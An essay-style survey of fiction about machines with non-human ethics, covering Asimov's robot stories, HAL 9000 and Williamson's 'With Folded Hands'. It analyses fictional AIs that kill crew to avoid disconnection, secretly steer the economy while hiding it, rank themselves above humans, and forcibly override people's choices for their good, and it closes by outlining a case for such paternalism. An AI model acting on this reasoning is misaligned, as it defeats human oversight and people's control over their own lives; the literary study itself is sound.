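# Fiction about intelligent machines with non-human ethics, and why it unsettles readers

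## What it means for a fictional machine to have a non-human ethics

Intelligent machines are among the oldest characters in imaginative literature and among the most common in science fiction. Most are servants, rebels or companions, and most want things that human readers easily understand, such as freedom, revenge, company or survival. In a smaller group of stories, most of them from the 1940s onward, the machine is at least as intelligent as its makers and acts on moral principles that lead it to do things people find intolerable. Readers often find these machines unsettling even when nobody in the story is cruel, and philosophers, critics and psychologists have tried to explain why.

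A non-human ethics is a stable set of values that guides a character's choices and ranks some outcomes in an order that hardly anyone, anywhere, has accepted. This excludes passing whims and creeds that a robot recites but never acts on. It also excludes unusual human views, which vary widely. People have held that honour outranks life, and that a lie is wrong even when it would save a friend from a murderer, so a machine with either view still has a human ethics. A machine with a non-human ethics may agree with people about nearly everything else. Its values need not be worse than ours, and a reader might come to think that the machine is right.

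### The computer that will not open the door

In a hypothetical story, a fire breaks out in a ship's storeroom while an engineer is inside. She asks the ship's computer to let her out into the corridor, and it refuses. A writer could give the computer at least four reasons for refusing, but the door would look the same to her in every case.

If the computer is malicious, it tells her that she will burn, that this is murder, and that it has been waiting for the chance since she talked of replacing it. A malicious character knows the human standard and defies it. Moral argument would not help her, because the computer already agrees with her about what is wrong. She might escape by threatening it, bargaining with it, or begging until its grudge fades. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", is malicious in this way, and torments the last few people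 alive because it blames them for its misery.

A malfunctioning computer would sound much kinder. It would tell the engineer that the corridor has no air and that the closed door is keeping her alive, when the corridor is full of air and a pressure gauge has failed. The computer has the same goal as she does, but fails by its own standard. It would open the door if she got it to read a second gauge.

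An amoral machine has goals but no standard of right and wrong. Suppose an amoral computer refuses to let the engineer out of a smoky storeroom because the smoke would spoil the cargo. It does not hate her, and it does not think itself justified either, because it has no use for the idea of justification. If she says, "You are letting me die," it takes this as a statement of fact rather than an accusation. But if she points out that nobody else aboard can repair the refrigeration, it lets her out, since the delivery now depends on her. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* similarly describes robots in fiction and film as efficient, unemotional and set on a fixed goal whatever the consequences.

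In a version where the computer has a non-human ethics, it believes that every living thing counts equally, whatever its size. A film of bacteria covers the corridor walls, and heat and smoke from the open door would kill billions of them. The computer tells the engineer that it is sorry, but it cannot rank her above them merely because she is the one able to ask. It offers to keep talking to her until the end and says that it would accept the same verdict on itself. All its gauges work, and threats do not sway it. It changes its mind when the engineer argues from its own values, pointing out that her body carries tens of trillions of bacteria, which will burn when she does. The computer apologizes and opens the door at once. She survives, knowing that it did so to save the bacteria.

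The hard distinction to draw is between amorality and a non-human ethics. The computer that guards its cargo and the computer that counts bacteria both weigh costs without ill will, and each has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake. But the computer that counts bacteria thinks the engineer *ought* to agree with it. It gives reasons, would hold itself to the same rule, and would think itself guilty if it broke that rule. The computer that guards its cargo makes no claim about what she ought to think. Authors often leave the question open, and several famous characters could be read either way.

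### What "unaligned" means

In AI research, alignment is the match between a system's aims and what people want from it. An AI is unaligned when its goals or values conflict with those of the people it affects. Car wheels can be out of alignment even when each is perfectly round, because they point in different directions. "Unaligned" suits these characters because it doesn't imply that they are evil or faulty. The computer that counts bacteria is scrupulous, and a computer's goals can conflict with people's while it works as well as it ever did.

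"Unaligned" is a broader term than "having a non-human ethics", because it also covers the malicious computer and the amoral one. The computer with the broken gauge is aligned, since it and the engineer have the same goal. A machine could also hold a non-human ethics for years without any conflict, if its odd rankings never affected anyone. On the burning ship, for example, the subject of bacteria might never have come up without the fire.

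The problem of value alignment was familiar in fiction long before anyone had built a working AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, lists value alignment, control, immortality and enslavement among the subjects that stories have explored.

### A short history

Few artificial servants in early stories had values of their own. Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, describes attendants made of gold, with intelligence in their hearts, who serve the smith-god Hephaestus. For most of the next 2,600 years, artificial servants were either loyal or a warning against their makers' pride. Medieval rumour credited the scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question. The Royal Society notes that those stories end badly, sometimes with a terrified layman smashing the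 head.

The English writer Samuel Butler imagined a future for machines separate from ours. He was living in New Zealand when the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his article "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863. His novel *Erewhon* appeared in 1872, and in a later preface he said the article was the part he had written first. The novel's chapter "The Book of the Machines" argues that an observer who saw the Earth when it was only a hot ball with a cooling crust would have sworn that consciousness could never come out of it, and that people who swear the same about machines may be making the same mistake.

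In an 1863 article, Butler predicts that people will find themselves the inferior race, weaker than the machines and also behind them in "that moral quality of self-control" (reprinted in The Wire's *thinking intelligently about machine intelligence*). His machines do not have a non-human ethics, because they are superior by a human standard that people already accept and break. *Robots as morally superior slaves across two literary case studies* (Ranebo, 2023) traces the idea of morally superior machines in two recent novels, Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* and Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*.

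The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play of 1920, published in English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). A factory on an island makes artificial workers by the hundred thousand, and they revolt and kill everyone on Earth but one man. The play is useful for testing the distinctions above because its characters argue about them. In the first act the robots have no standards at all. The manager asks one of them, Marius, whether he would be sorry to take a fellow robot to the dissecting room, and Marius replies that he cannot tell. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a breakdown in the mechanism and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, thinks it may be a kind of revolt, and so a sign that the robot has a will.

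Ten years later, Helena proves closer to the truth. At her request, the factory's physiologist has secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more human, and one of these, Radius, announces that he wants to be master over people. His ethics is horrifying because he has borrowed it from humans. When the last man alive asks the robots why they destroyed mankind, Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," and advises him to read history.

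In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots' attitude to work looks non-human. Their manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and then go back to work, because work must not stop. A year after their victory, they have dug a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for what they make. When the one surviving human, whom they spared because he works with his hands, asks whom it is all for, they say it is for future generations, though they cannot reproduce and will all be dead within twenty years. Čapek may have meant this as satire on industry and revolution, and human zealots have said similar things about labour. Still, the robots value output above any use for it, which comes close to a set of values that no human has lived by.

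Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the plot in which a creature turns on its maker, and pulp magazines between the wars repeated it with robots until it became a formula. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" and complained that it made no sense as engineering, because people put hilts on knives and would likewise put safeguards in robots. His own robots obey built-in laws against harming people. Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar, remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that if those laws worked perfectly there would be no story. A writer who rules out revolt still needs some source of trouble, which helps explain why magazines in the 1940s turned to machines that cause it while behaving well. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), for example, guard people from all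 harm whether they like it or not.

In the 1960s, room-sized computers gave writers a model for a mind without a body. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has a character that lives in a mainframe and takes on several personalities, and in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 kills most of its ship's crew. Because such a character has no face to read, the audience must judge it by what it says and does, which puts its reasons at the centre of the story.

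To give a machine a non-human ethics, a writer needs only to change what it ranks above what and then follow the consequences honestly. The computer that counts bacteria speaks ordinary English, has good manners, and is strange in only one respect. Showing a whole alien mind from within is a different task, and stories that attempt it are more open to a complaint made in *Agent 002* (2025), a story about how AI might destroy humanity, which the economist Jakub Growiec wrote in Polish and translated into English with the language model GPT-4o. In the prologue, the narrator mocks the whole tradition, complaining that humans cannot imagine anyone intelligent who is not human: the Greek gods were just like Greeks, and the Lion King was a lion in name only. The complaint has a good deal of merit. The Royal Society's account of why fictional AI is so often humanoid gives similar reasons, which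 are that people take themselves as the model of a clever being, picture machines in human jobs, and need actors for the screen.

### Hopes, fears and control

The most widely used classification of this literature comes from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and groups its findings into four hopes, each connected to a fear by the issue of control.

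People hope that AI will give them much longer lives (immortality) and fear that they will lose their identity on the way (inhumanity). Which one they get depends on who decides how much of a person to replace. They hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence), depending on whether they gave up the work or lost it. They hope for machines that meet every desire (gratification) and fear drifting towards those machines and away from one another without having chosen to (alienation). They also hope that machines will overpower their enemies (dominance) and fear that the machines will overpower their owners (uprising), so the outcome depends on who commands the machines. *R.U.R.* covers most of these hopes and fears. The manager promises an end to poverty and toil, but workers lose their jobs, governments buy robots as soldiers, and the robots turn on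 humans.

Control, or the loss of it, also recurred in films about AI in an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles described by the Royal Society. Dihal offered a reason in a lecture: people can get what they hope for only from machines with humanlike qualities, and those qualities leave the machines free to refuse.

The four pairs of hopes and fears describe English-language Western stories and sort them by what happens to people rather than by the machine's reasons, so a non-human ethics fits them badly. Uprising is the closest match, but it also includes AM's hatred and Radius's ambition. The other three fears do not require the machine to have values; a power loom can make a weaver obsolete. In some stories, the hopes are even fulfilled completely. Williamson's robots abolish work and danger, as people had wished, and the result is a nightmare because the robots' idea of a good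 life differs from that of the people living it.

A survey of the British public suggests that the hopeful half of the scheme can disturb people too. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put the eight ideas to 1,078 people, some years before chatbots came into general use. Uprising worried 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent. The researchers had meant "the perfect friend", always there to listen and ready to meet every desire, as a hope, but it worried 30 per cent and excited only 11 per cent. When they asked people to describe AI, 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

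"Creepy" differs from "scary" because a person can call a thing creepy without expecting any harm from it, and a scheme built on control explains little of that reaction. Suppose the ship's computer obeys every order. It opens the door when the engineer commands it to, and gently tells her as she runs past that it hopes she will think about the ones on the wall. None of the four fears has come true, but she may still not want to sleep aboard that ship.

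## Machines that follow their rules to unwanted results

A machine can obey its makers and still do something none of them wanted, because people write rules for the situations they expect. Eventually the machine meets one they did not expect, applies the rules as written, and endangers somebody. Fairy tales about wishes work in much the same way, but the genie often enjoys the trouble he causes. In robot stories, nobody has to mean any harm, and the machine may defend its decision better than people can argue against it.

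Isaac Asimov specialised in this pattern. He recalls in *The Complete Robot* that as a teenager he sorted the robot stories he read into two kinds: "Robot-as-Menace", which soon bored him, and "Robot-as-Pathos", in which cruel people mistreat lovable robots. While writing his first robot story in 1939, he began to picture robots as industrial products that engineers had fitted with safety features. People working in AI later told him that those features would make a good guide for real machines. Many of his plots depend on the features going wrong.

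### The Three Laws of Robotics

The safety features are three laws, which first appeared together in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). Engineers build them into the deepest level of every robot's brain:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

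Each law applies only when it doesn't conflict with those above it. A robot will walk into a fire if someone orders it to, but will refuse an order to push a person in. It will ignore an order to stand still if it sees a child about to fall in.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have one modern robot, called Speedy. The photocell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing, and the engineers need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later he has not come back, and his radio signal shows that he has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the engineers ride out to him on two antique robots, he staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

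Powell works out what has happened. Donovan gave the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it was weak. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so his makers had strengthened his drive to protect himself. Carbon monoxide seeping out of the ground near the pool would corrode his iron body. Obedience pulls him toward the pool until he gets so close that self-preservation becomes the stronger drive and pushes him back. He stays at the distance where the two are equal, with half the paths in his brain out of order, which is why he seems drunk.

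The laws as worded should make this impossible, because they always put obedience above self-preservation. But Speedy's brain contains drives of different strengths rather than a ranked list, so obedience comes first only while the drive to obey is stronger.

A toy calculation (an illustration, not Asimov's) shows where the circle would lie. Suppose that the danger is greatest at the edge of the pool and fades evenly to nothing 1,000 metres away. Let *w* be the strength of the order, which is the same everywhere, and *s* the strength of Speedy's urge to retreat when he is at the edge. At a distance of *d* metres, that urge has fallen to *s* × (1 − *d*/1,000). He circles where it equals the order:

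*w* = *s* × (1 − *d*/1,000), which gives *d* = 1,000 × (1 − *w*/*s*)

If *w* is greater than *s*, the order wins at every distance and the robot goes straight to the pool.

| Situation | *w* | *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order, ordinary robot | 20 | 15 | Reaches the pool |
| Casual order, Speedy | 20 | 40 | Circles at 500 metres |
| Casual order, Speedy, twice the danger | 20 | 80 | Circles at 750 metres |
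| Urgent order, Speedy | 50 | 40 | Reaches the pool |

With these numbers, neither the casual order nor the strengthened drive would have caused trouble alone. The balance is also stable. If Speedy moves in to 400 metres, the urge to retreat rises to 24 and outweighs the order; if he moves out to 600, the urge falls to 16 and the order brings him back. Neither the urge nor the order affects his movement around the ring, so he is free to circle.

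The engineers first try to increase the danger. They have the old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats towards them, but he returns to his circle when the gas drifts away. Powell realizes that repeating this would only shift the balance between Speedy's two drives, and that only the First Law can overrule both. He walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him and calls for help. The antique robot he rode comes to save him, though he orders it to stay away. Then Speedy recovers and carries Powell into the shade.

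Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool, this time telling him to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in just over 42 minutes. Speedy wanted the engineers to live, as they did, so his values were never strange. Donovan could probably have prevented the problem by mentioning at the start that two men would die without the selenium.

### One word at a time

Speedy's problem comes from the strength of his drives, and better engineering might fix it. In other stories, Asimov keeps the strengths the same and changes what a law says or how a robot interprets it.

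Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), begins with robots that obey the First Law too strictly. Physicists at a base in the asteroids sometimes have to step into a weak field of gamma rays, which a person can safely stand for half an hour but which destroys a robot's brain. Whenever one does, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out and, unless the field is very weak, is destroyed before it reaches him. When the staff tell the robots that the man is safe, the robots reply that he might forget the time and stay for an hour. So the government orders a few robots with a shorter First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but does not require them to prevent harm.

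Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief robot psychologist, sees that the shorter law would let a robot kill. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man's head, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go breaks no law, because the robot expects to catch it. The robot could then change its mind and let the weight kill the man. The shorter law allows this too, because it leaves out the word "inaction".

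Calvin's colleague calls this an awful stretch of the imagination, and he has a point, since no robot in the story kills anyone that way. The crisis begins when a tired physicist swears at one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it but have the full First Law. To find it, Calvin tells the robots that they would have to cross deadly electric cables to reach a man in a chair, then drops a weight towards him. A force beam knocks the weight aside. She expects the 62 ordinary robots to run forward and Nestor 10 to sit still, but all 63 sit still.

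One of the robots, evidently Nestor 10, has persuaded the rest that a robot which dies on the way saves nobody, and that someone else might need it later. The word "inaction" is still in their First Law, but they stay in their seats because they accept this respectable argument about consequences. The full wording therefore offers less protection than Calvin assumed. When she finally tricks Nestor 10 into giving itself away, it tries to attack her. Its motive is apparently wounded pride, a very human one, at being outwitted by a slow, weak human.

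"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the same book, extends the First Law instead of shortening it. Powerful computers called the Machines run the economy of each region of the world, and small things have begun to go wrong. World Steel is overproducing, a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule, and output has fallen at Spain's Almadén mercury mines. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, finds that several of the people responsible belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of sabotage and wants to outlaw the society.

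Calvin tells him that the Machines caused the setbacks themselves, so that their opponents would lose influence. The Machines know who tends to disobey them and adjust their instructions to allow for it. Because they work for everyone at once, they apply the First Law to humanity rather than to a single human being. Losing the Machines would cause economic upheaval, which would harm humanity, so they must protect themselves, even if that slightly harms a few individuals. They will not explain any of this, because people might be unhappy to learn that the Machines are in charge, and the Machines count unhappiness as harm.

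The problem here is the word "harm". A bystander can usually tell whether one person has been harmed by looking for a burn or a broken leg, but nobody can inspect humanity that way. Calvin herself says that humanity's greatest good might lie in a return to farming, vast cities, a caste system or complete anarchy, and that only the Machines know which. In one of Asimov's later stories, the same law that led the Machines to rule the world has led them to shut themselves down, because they decided that humanity's dependence on them was harmful. In the novel *Foundation and Earth* (1986), a robot who has long tried to follow a law about humanity admits that he could never decide what would injure it, since humanity is an abstraction.

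Byerley thinks the Machines' rule is horrible, while Calvin suggests it may be wonderful. It is gentler than the rule of the humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", and one of the Machines' victims merely loses his factory and gets another job. But no one chose to be governed by the Machines, whose rule was an unintended result of their makers' attempt to stop robots from hurting people.

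In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the Machines have resigned, and the robots' laws go wrong over the meaning of "human being". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings, and opponents of robots object that this includes children, criminals and fools. Keith Harriman, the manufacturer's director of research, therefore builds robots that can judge whose orders deserve to be obeyed. He asks the most advanced of them, George Ten, how to make the public accept robots on Earth, hoping that a mind unlike his own will see an answer he has missed. George Ten proposes tiny robot birds that catch insect pests and are so simple that they need no laws. The government is delighted, and Harriman puts George Ten into storage beside an earlier model, George Nine.

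The two robots whisper to each other on very little power, and one conversation takes them a month. They agree that they can't apply the Second Law until they know what a human being is. They reject appearance as a test, because a wise person and a fool may look equally human, and decide to obey whoever is fittest in mind, character and knowledge. When George Ten asks which of the reasoning individuals George Nine has met is best by that standard, George Nine names George Ten.

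George Ten objects that he is a robot, and that George Nine's brain contains a test for telling metal from flesh. George Nine replies that his need to disregard shape and form is stronger than that test. They conclude that they are both human beings within the meaning of the Three Laws, and better ones than the rest. When duties conflict, they must therefore protect and obey their own kind before people of flesh. George Ten had this in mind when he proposed the robot birds, because he expects a public used to them to one day accept robots like him.

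Asimov remarks that he kept strictly to the Three Laws in this story, yet it is plainly a Robot-as-Menace story. It also comes closer to a non-human ethics than the other three. The Georges have a stable ranking, give reasons for it, and consider themselves bound by it. They bear people no grudge. Their premise that the wise should give the orders is respectable, and at least as old as Plato. But hardly any human being, as people define the term, would accept their conclusion.

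### HAL 9000 and the order to lie

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name (both 1968), has two conflicting duties. He must give the crew accurate information, but he must also hide the real purpose of their voyage from David Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake. According to SparkNotes's summary of the novel, only HAL and the three hibernating crew members on the ship know the purpose. The strain of hiding it first leads HAL to make small errors.

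In one of these errors, HAL predicts that the unit keeping the ship's antenna pointed at Earth will fail, but the astronauts test it and find nothing wrong. In Clarke's novel *2001*, Mission Control reports that its own two HAL 9000 computers attribute the error to a "programming conflict" in HAL, and begins to tell the astronauts how to disconnect him. At that moment the antenna swings away from Earth and the message breaks off. When Poole goes outside to bring the unit in for testing, his space pod, which HAL is controlling, hits him at ten miles an hour and kills him.

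HAL continues to cite rules after this. When Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation chambers, HAL suggests he take a stress pill. Bowman makes it an order, and HAL quotes a subroutine under which the computer must take command if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and says Bowman is in no condition to give orders intelligently. When Bowman threatens to disconnect him, HAL replies that this would be a terrible mistake. HAL gives in only when Bowman repeats the threat. As the first sleeper begins to wake, HAL opens the airlock doors.

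In *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, Szczerbakiewicz (2026) discusses HAL alongside Asimov's laws. Like Speedy, HAL is caught between two instructions. But Speedy also has a law that outranks both of his instructions, so Powell can free him by putting himself in danger. HAL has no such law, and danger to his crew does not stop him.

This doesn't explain why HAL kills anyone, since Speedy only ran in circles when he faced a similar conflict. In the film *2010* (1984), HAL is caught in a kind of loop because a United States government order to keep the mission secret conflicted with his programming to be honest. Mind Matters (2026) accepts the loop but questions how it would lead HAL to decide to kill the crew. One possible answer is that he would no longer have to lie to the astronauts if they were dead. Another is self-defence. According to LitCharts' summary of the novel, HAL might have endured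 the conflict if nobody had threatened to disconnect him, which to him meant death. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) offers a third motive, that he follows the logic of his mission until it requires killing. HAL could have had all three motives at once.

### Whether HAL is amoral

In July 2026 two writers disagreed about whether HAL has any morality. K. J. Khan, who writes science fiction, argued in Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026) that HAL is amoral and has only a reward function, a score that a system tries to maximize. His score depends on completing the mission. She compares him to a program that was meant to win a boat race but learned to earn more points by crashing its boat again and again. Lying to the crew goes against HAL's programming, so he finds a way to finish the mission without lying. Khan quotes Clarke's line that HAL would remove the source of his frustrations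 "without rancor" and "without pity".

Christopher L. Bennett, who also writes fiction about AI, replied in the comments that Khan had picked the one line that suited her. In the passages before it, Clarke writes that hiding the truth gave HAL a sense of wrongness, "of what, in a human being, would have been called guilt". HAL was "created innocent", and his link with Earth has become "the voice of a conscience he could no longer fully obey". Bennett argues that an amoral machine would have had no trouble lying or disobeying an order. HAL cannot bear to do either, and the conflict drives him mad.

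In her answer, Khan conceded that HAL is not wholly without a moral compass and said that she should have quoted more of the passages about guilt. She called him amoral because he can't reason beyond the morality that people programmed into him. She wrote that a human astronaut could have understood why the secret was worth keeping. HAL is distraught about hiding the truth but has no qualms about killing the crew. That would be evil in a person, but Khan sees the deaths as an accident because she does not think that HAL is truly a moral agent.

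The novel supports Bennett on whether HAL is amoral. HAL has a standard of right and wrong, which an amoral machine lacks, and he suffers when he falls short of it. Clarke qualifies HAL's guilt as what people would call guilt in a human being, but he mentions HAL's conscience without any such qualification. It is also unclear whether this conscience is merely programmed. SuperSummary's *2001*, a study guide, treats HAL's guilt as having arisen without human design.

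It is harder to settle whether HAL is a moral agent. The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* introduces a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that the law requires for murder, and how anyone could know that a computer had one. Clarke can avoid this problem because a novelist can report what HAL is thinking, while a court would have only the ship's records and Bowman's testimony.

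Khan's revised claim is better than her original, because HAL's conscience does seem to cover lying but not killing. Even someone who would not lie to a murderer to save a friend would hardly kill the friend to avoid lying to him. If HAL killed to avoid lying, his ethics would be non-human. But the novel also gives him a much more ordinary motive, the belief that he is about to die.

The film only hints that HAL has a troubled conscience. Just before he reports the faulty unit, he asks whether Bowman has had second thoughts about the mission. No narrator explains the question, and a viewer who later hears HAL calmly refuse to open the pod bay doors may reasonably conclude, as Khan did, that he has no conscience at all. Keith Rose, another commenter at Reactor, pointed out that Kubrick preferred an ambiguous story, and that neither the film nor the novel has the final say because Kubrick and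 Clarke developed the screenplay and the novel side by side.

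## Machines that protect people against their will

HAL's crew might have come home if he had put their safety first. In many other stories the machine does put people's safety or happiness first, and they find life with it unbearable. Such machines practise paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm, which gives it a reason to interfere with almost everything people do. Jack Williamson's robots do interfere this much, though Asimov's seldom do.

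### "With Folded Hands"

Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, which also ran Asimov's robot stories. Sam Moskowitz later reprinted it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new showroom on what was a vacant lot. The staff are small, graceful black robots called humanoids, and a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. Each wears a name plate with their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

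The next morning a humanoid comes to Underhill's office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service. Underhill says he prefers to take care of himself, and the humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

The humanoids begin by offering a free trial. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts a humanoid while he is out, and by evening it has cleaned the house, done her hair, given their daughter a music lesson and cooked the most elaborate dinner he can remember. He orders it to leave, but it says it can go only if Aurora asks. Meanwhile nobody buys the androids he sells, and the bank calls in his loans. He loses the business without signing anything when humanoids arrive at his agency with eviction orders and a bulldozer.

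At home, the humanoids put in doors, windows and bath taps that only they can work, since a person might fall or drown. They take away Underhill's tools, his son's football and skates, and Aurora's kitchen knives and sewing needles. They no longer let her drive. They remove her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and then her candy, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. When Underhill asks sarcastically whether the new games room will have wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and can splinter, and offers him plastic ones.

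Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids. A discovery of his had led to a war that wiped out most life on Wing IV, so he built machines that nobody could turn to war or crime, with a directive that nobody could change. Years later a stranger crossed burning lava fields to shoot him. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain, and he woke up smiling and told Sledge how much he liked them. Sledge toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate his machines, and found people idle in luxury with nothing left to attempt. When he tried to amend the directive, the humanoids sent him into exile.

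Sledge had also given himself an exemption, under which the humanoids may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks. While it protects him, he and Underhill build a weapon meant to destroy Wing IV. The weapon fails, and a humanoid breaks down the door and disconnects it, explaining that Sledge's freedom ranks below the Prime Directive. The humanoids knew about the project all along and let him finish because they wanted the device as a source of power. Sledge collapses. Now that the directive is safe, his exemption applies again, and the humanoid stands over him without moving until he gasps that he gives up the exemption.

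In hospital the next day, Sledge is pink, cheerful and bandaged at the back of the head. A humanoid tells Underhill that it has removed a benign tumour, which it says gave Sledge the delusion that he had created the humanoids and disliked them. Sledge says they are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. On the drive home, the humanoid notices that Underhill is shaking and asks whether he is unwell. He tells it that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him.

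### The crib

In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson said the story had two origins. He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether well-meant inventions might end in disaster. He also had an unfinished piece about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat and radiation that would kill a man. He took his theme from this piece, that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

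Williamson realized only much later where the story's feeling came from. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and she kept him in a crib his father had built long after he needed to get out and crawl. He said this left him deeply distrustful of benevolent protection and frustrated at being held back by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

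The atomic bomb influenced the history Jack Williamson gave Sledge, the inventor of the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", but Williamson's overprotected early childhood explains more of what disturbs readers. The humanoids coo, purr and never lose their tempers. Underhill, the protagonist, badly wants to hit one but sees that it would be futile.

Williamson also called the humanoids "a sort of metaphor for society" in *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview with Tibbetts. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, reads them more narrowly as the socialist state, which takes over private firms and merges them into one producer. That reading fits the fate of Underhill's agency well, but it fits Williamson's own views less neatly, since he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard points out that Williamson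 looked at Asimov's kindly robots from another angle instead of going back to the hostile robots of the pulps, which holds whatever one's politics.

### The machine's argument

The humanoids never set out their reasoning in full, but most of what they say and do fits this argument:

1. Suffering and early death are bad.
2. The humanoids can prevent them better than people can.
3. Choosing for oneself has no value apart from the safety and happiness it brings.
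4. Therefore the humanoids should overrule any choice that would leave a person less safe or less happy.

Few readers will deny that suffering is bad, but many will object that the humanoids cause it, because Aurora weeps and her son tries to run away. Williamson anticipated this objection and answered it with the operation on Sledge's brain. Even Underhill, who hates the humanoids, admits that Sledge is happy afterward. If suffering is all that matters, operating on a man so that he stops objecting is as good as removing the cause of his suffering.

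A reader can object that such happiness is fake. Sledge has lost his life's work and doesn't know it, and most people would not want to be happy that way. But the reader has to object for Sledge, because he no longer would. Williamson meant to go further in the sequel, *The Humanoids*, serialized in a magazine in 1948 and published as a book in 1949. He told McCaffery that he had planned to end it with the humanoids brainwashing everyone, told from the viewpoint of people who now thought they were happy.

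John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, persuaded Williamson to bring in psychic powers, and the novel's published ending was so ambiguous that no two of about 50 newspaper reviewers read it the same way. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* finds the novel more hopeful than the novelette, while Stoddard wonders whether its praise of the humanoids is grim irony, like the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Williamson thought the novelette had made the point better. One advantage of the novelette is that Underhill is still himself on the last page and knows exactly what he is pretending.

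The most harmful claim is that choice has no value of its own, as some arithmetic with invented numbers shows. Suppose Underhill's son gets 10 units of enjoyment from an afternoon's skating and runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of an injury that would take away 20,000 units. The expected loss is 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 units, so a sensible parent lets him go. But the humanoids believe they can give him the same 10 units safely, by operating on him if they have to, so to them skating has no extra benefit to outweigh the expected loss. By the same reasoning they ban wooden blocks, even if blocks are a thousand times safer than skates, which is why the list of banned things never stops growing. If choosing for himself were worth just 3 units, the boy could keep both the skates and the blocks.

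John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. One of his reasons was that people usually know their own interests best, but the humanoids understand health and danger far better than Underhill does. Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character only by choosing, and that someone who lets others plan his life needs no talent beyond an ape's gift for imitation. This objection applies however well the humanoids plan.

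Mill did allow one kind of interference. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, whereas the humanoids would pull down the bridge.

However, respecting people's choices would not fix everything that goes wrong in the story. Underhill's daughter, Gay, wants to be a great violinist. The humanoids let her keep her violin and teach her well, until one evening she tells her father that she is giving it up because she could never be as good as they are. Nobody forces her to quit, and the humanoids' presence would still have ended her ambition if they had asked permission before every act.

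### The case for the humanoids

People often overrule others for their own good. They make children go to the dentist, require seat belts, keep some drugs behind the pharmacist's counter and hold on to a stranger who is about to jump. Anyone who accepts these things agrees that safety sometimes outweighs choice, and disagrees with the humanoids about how often.

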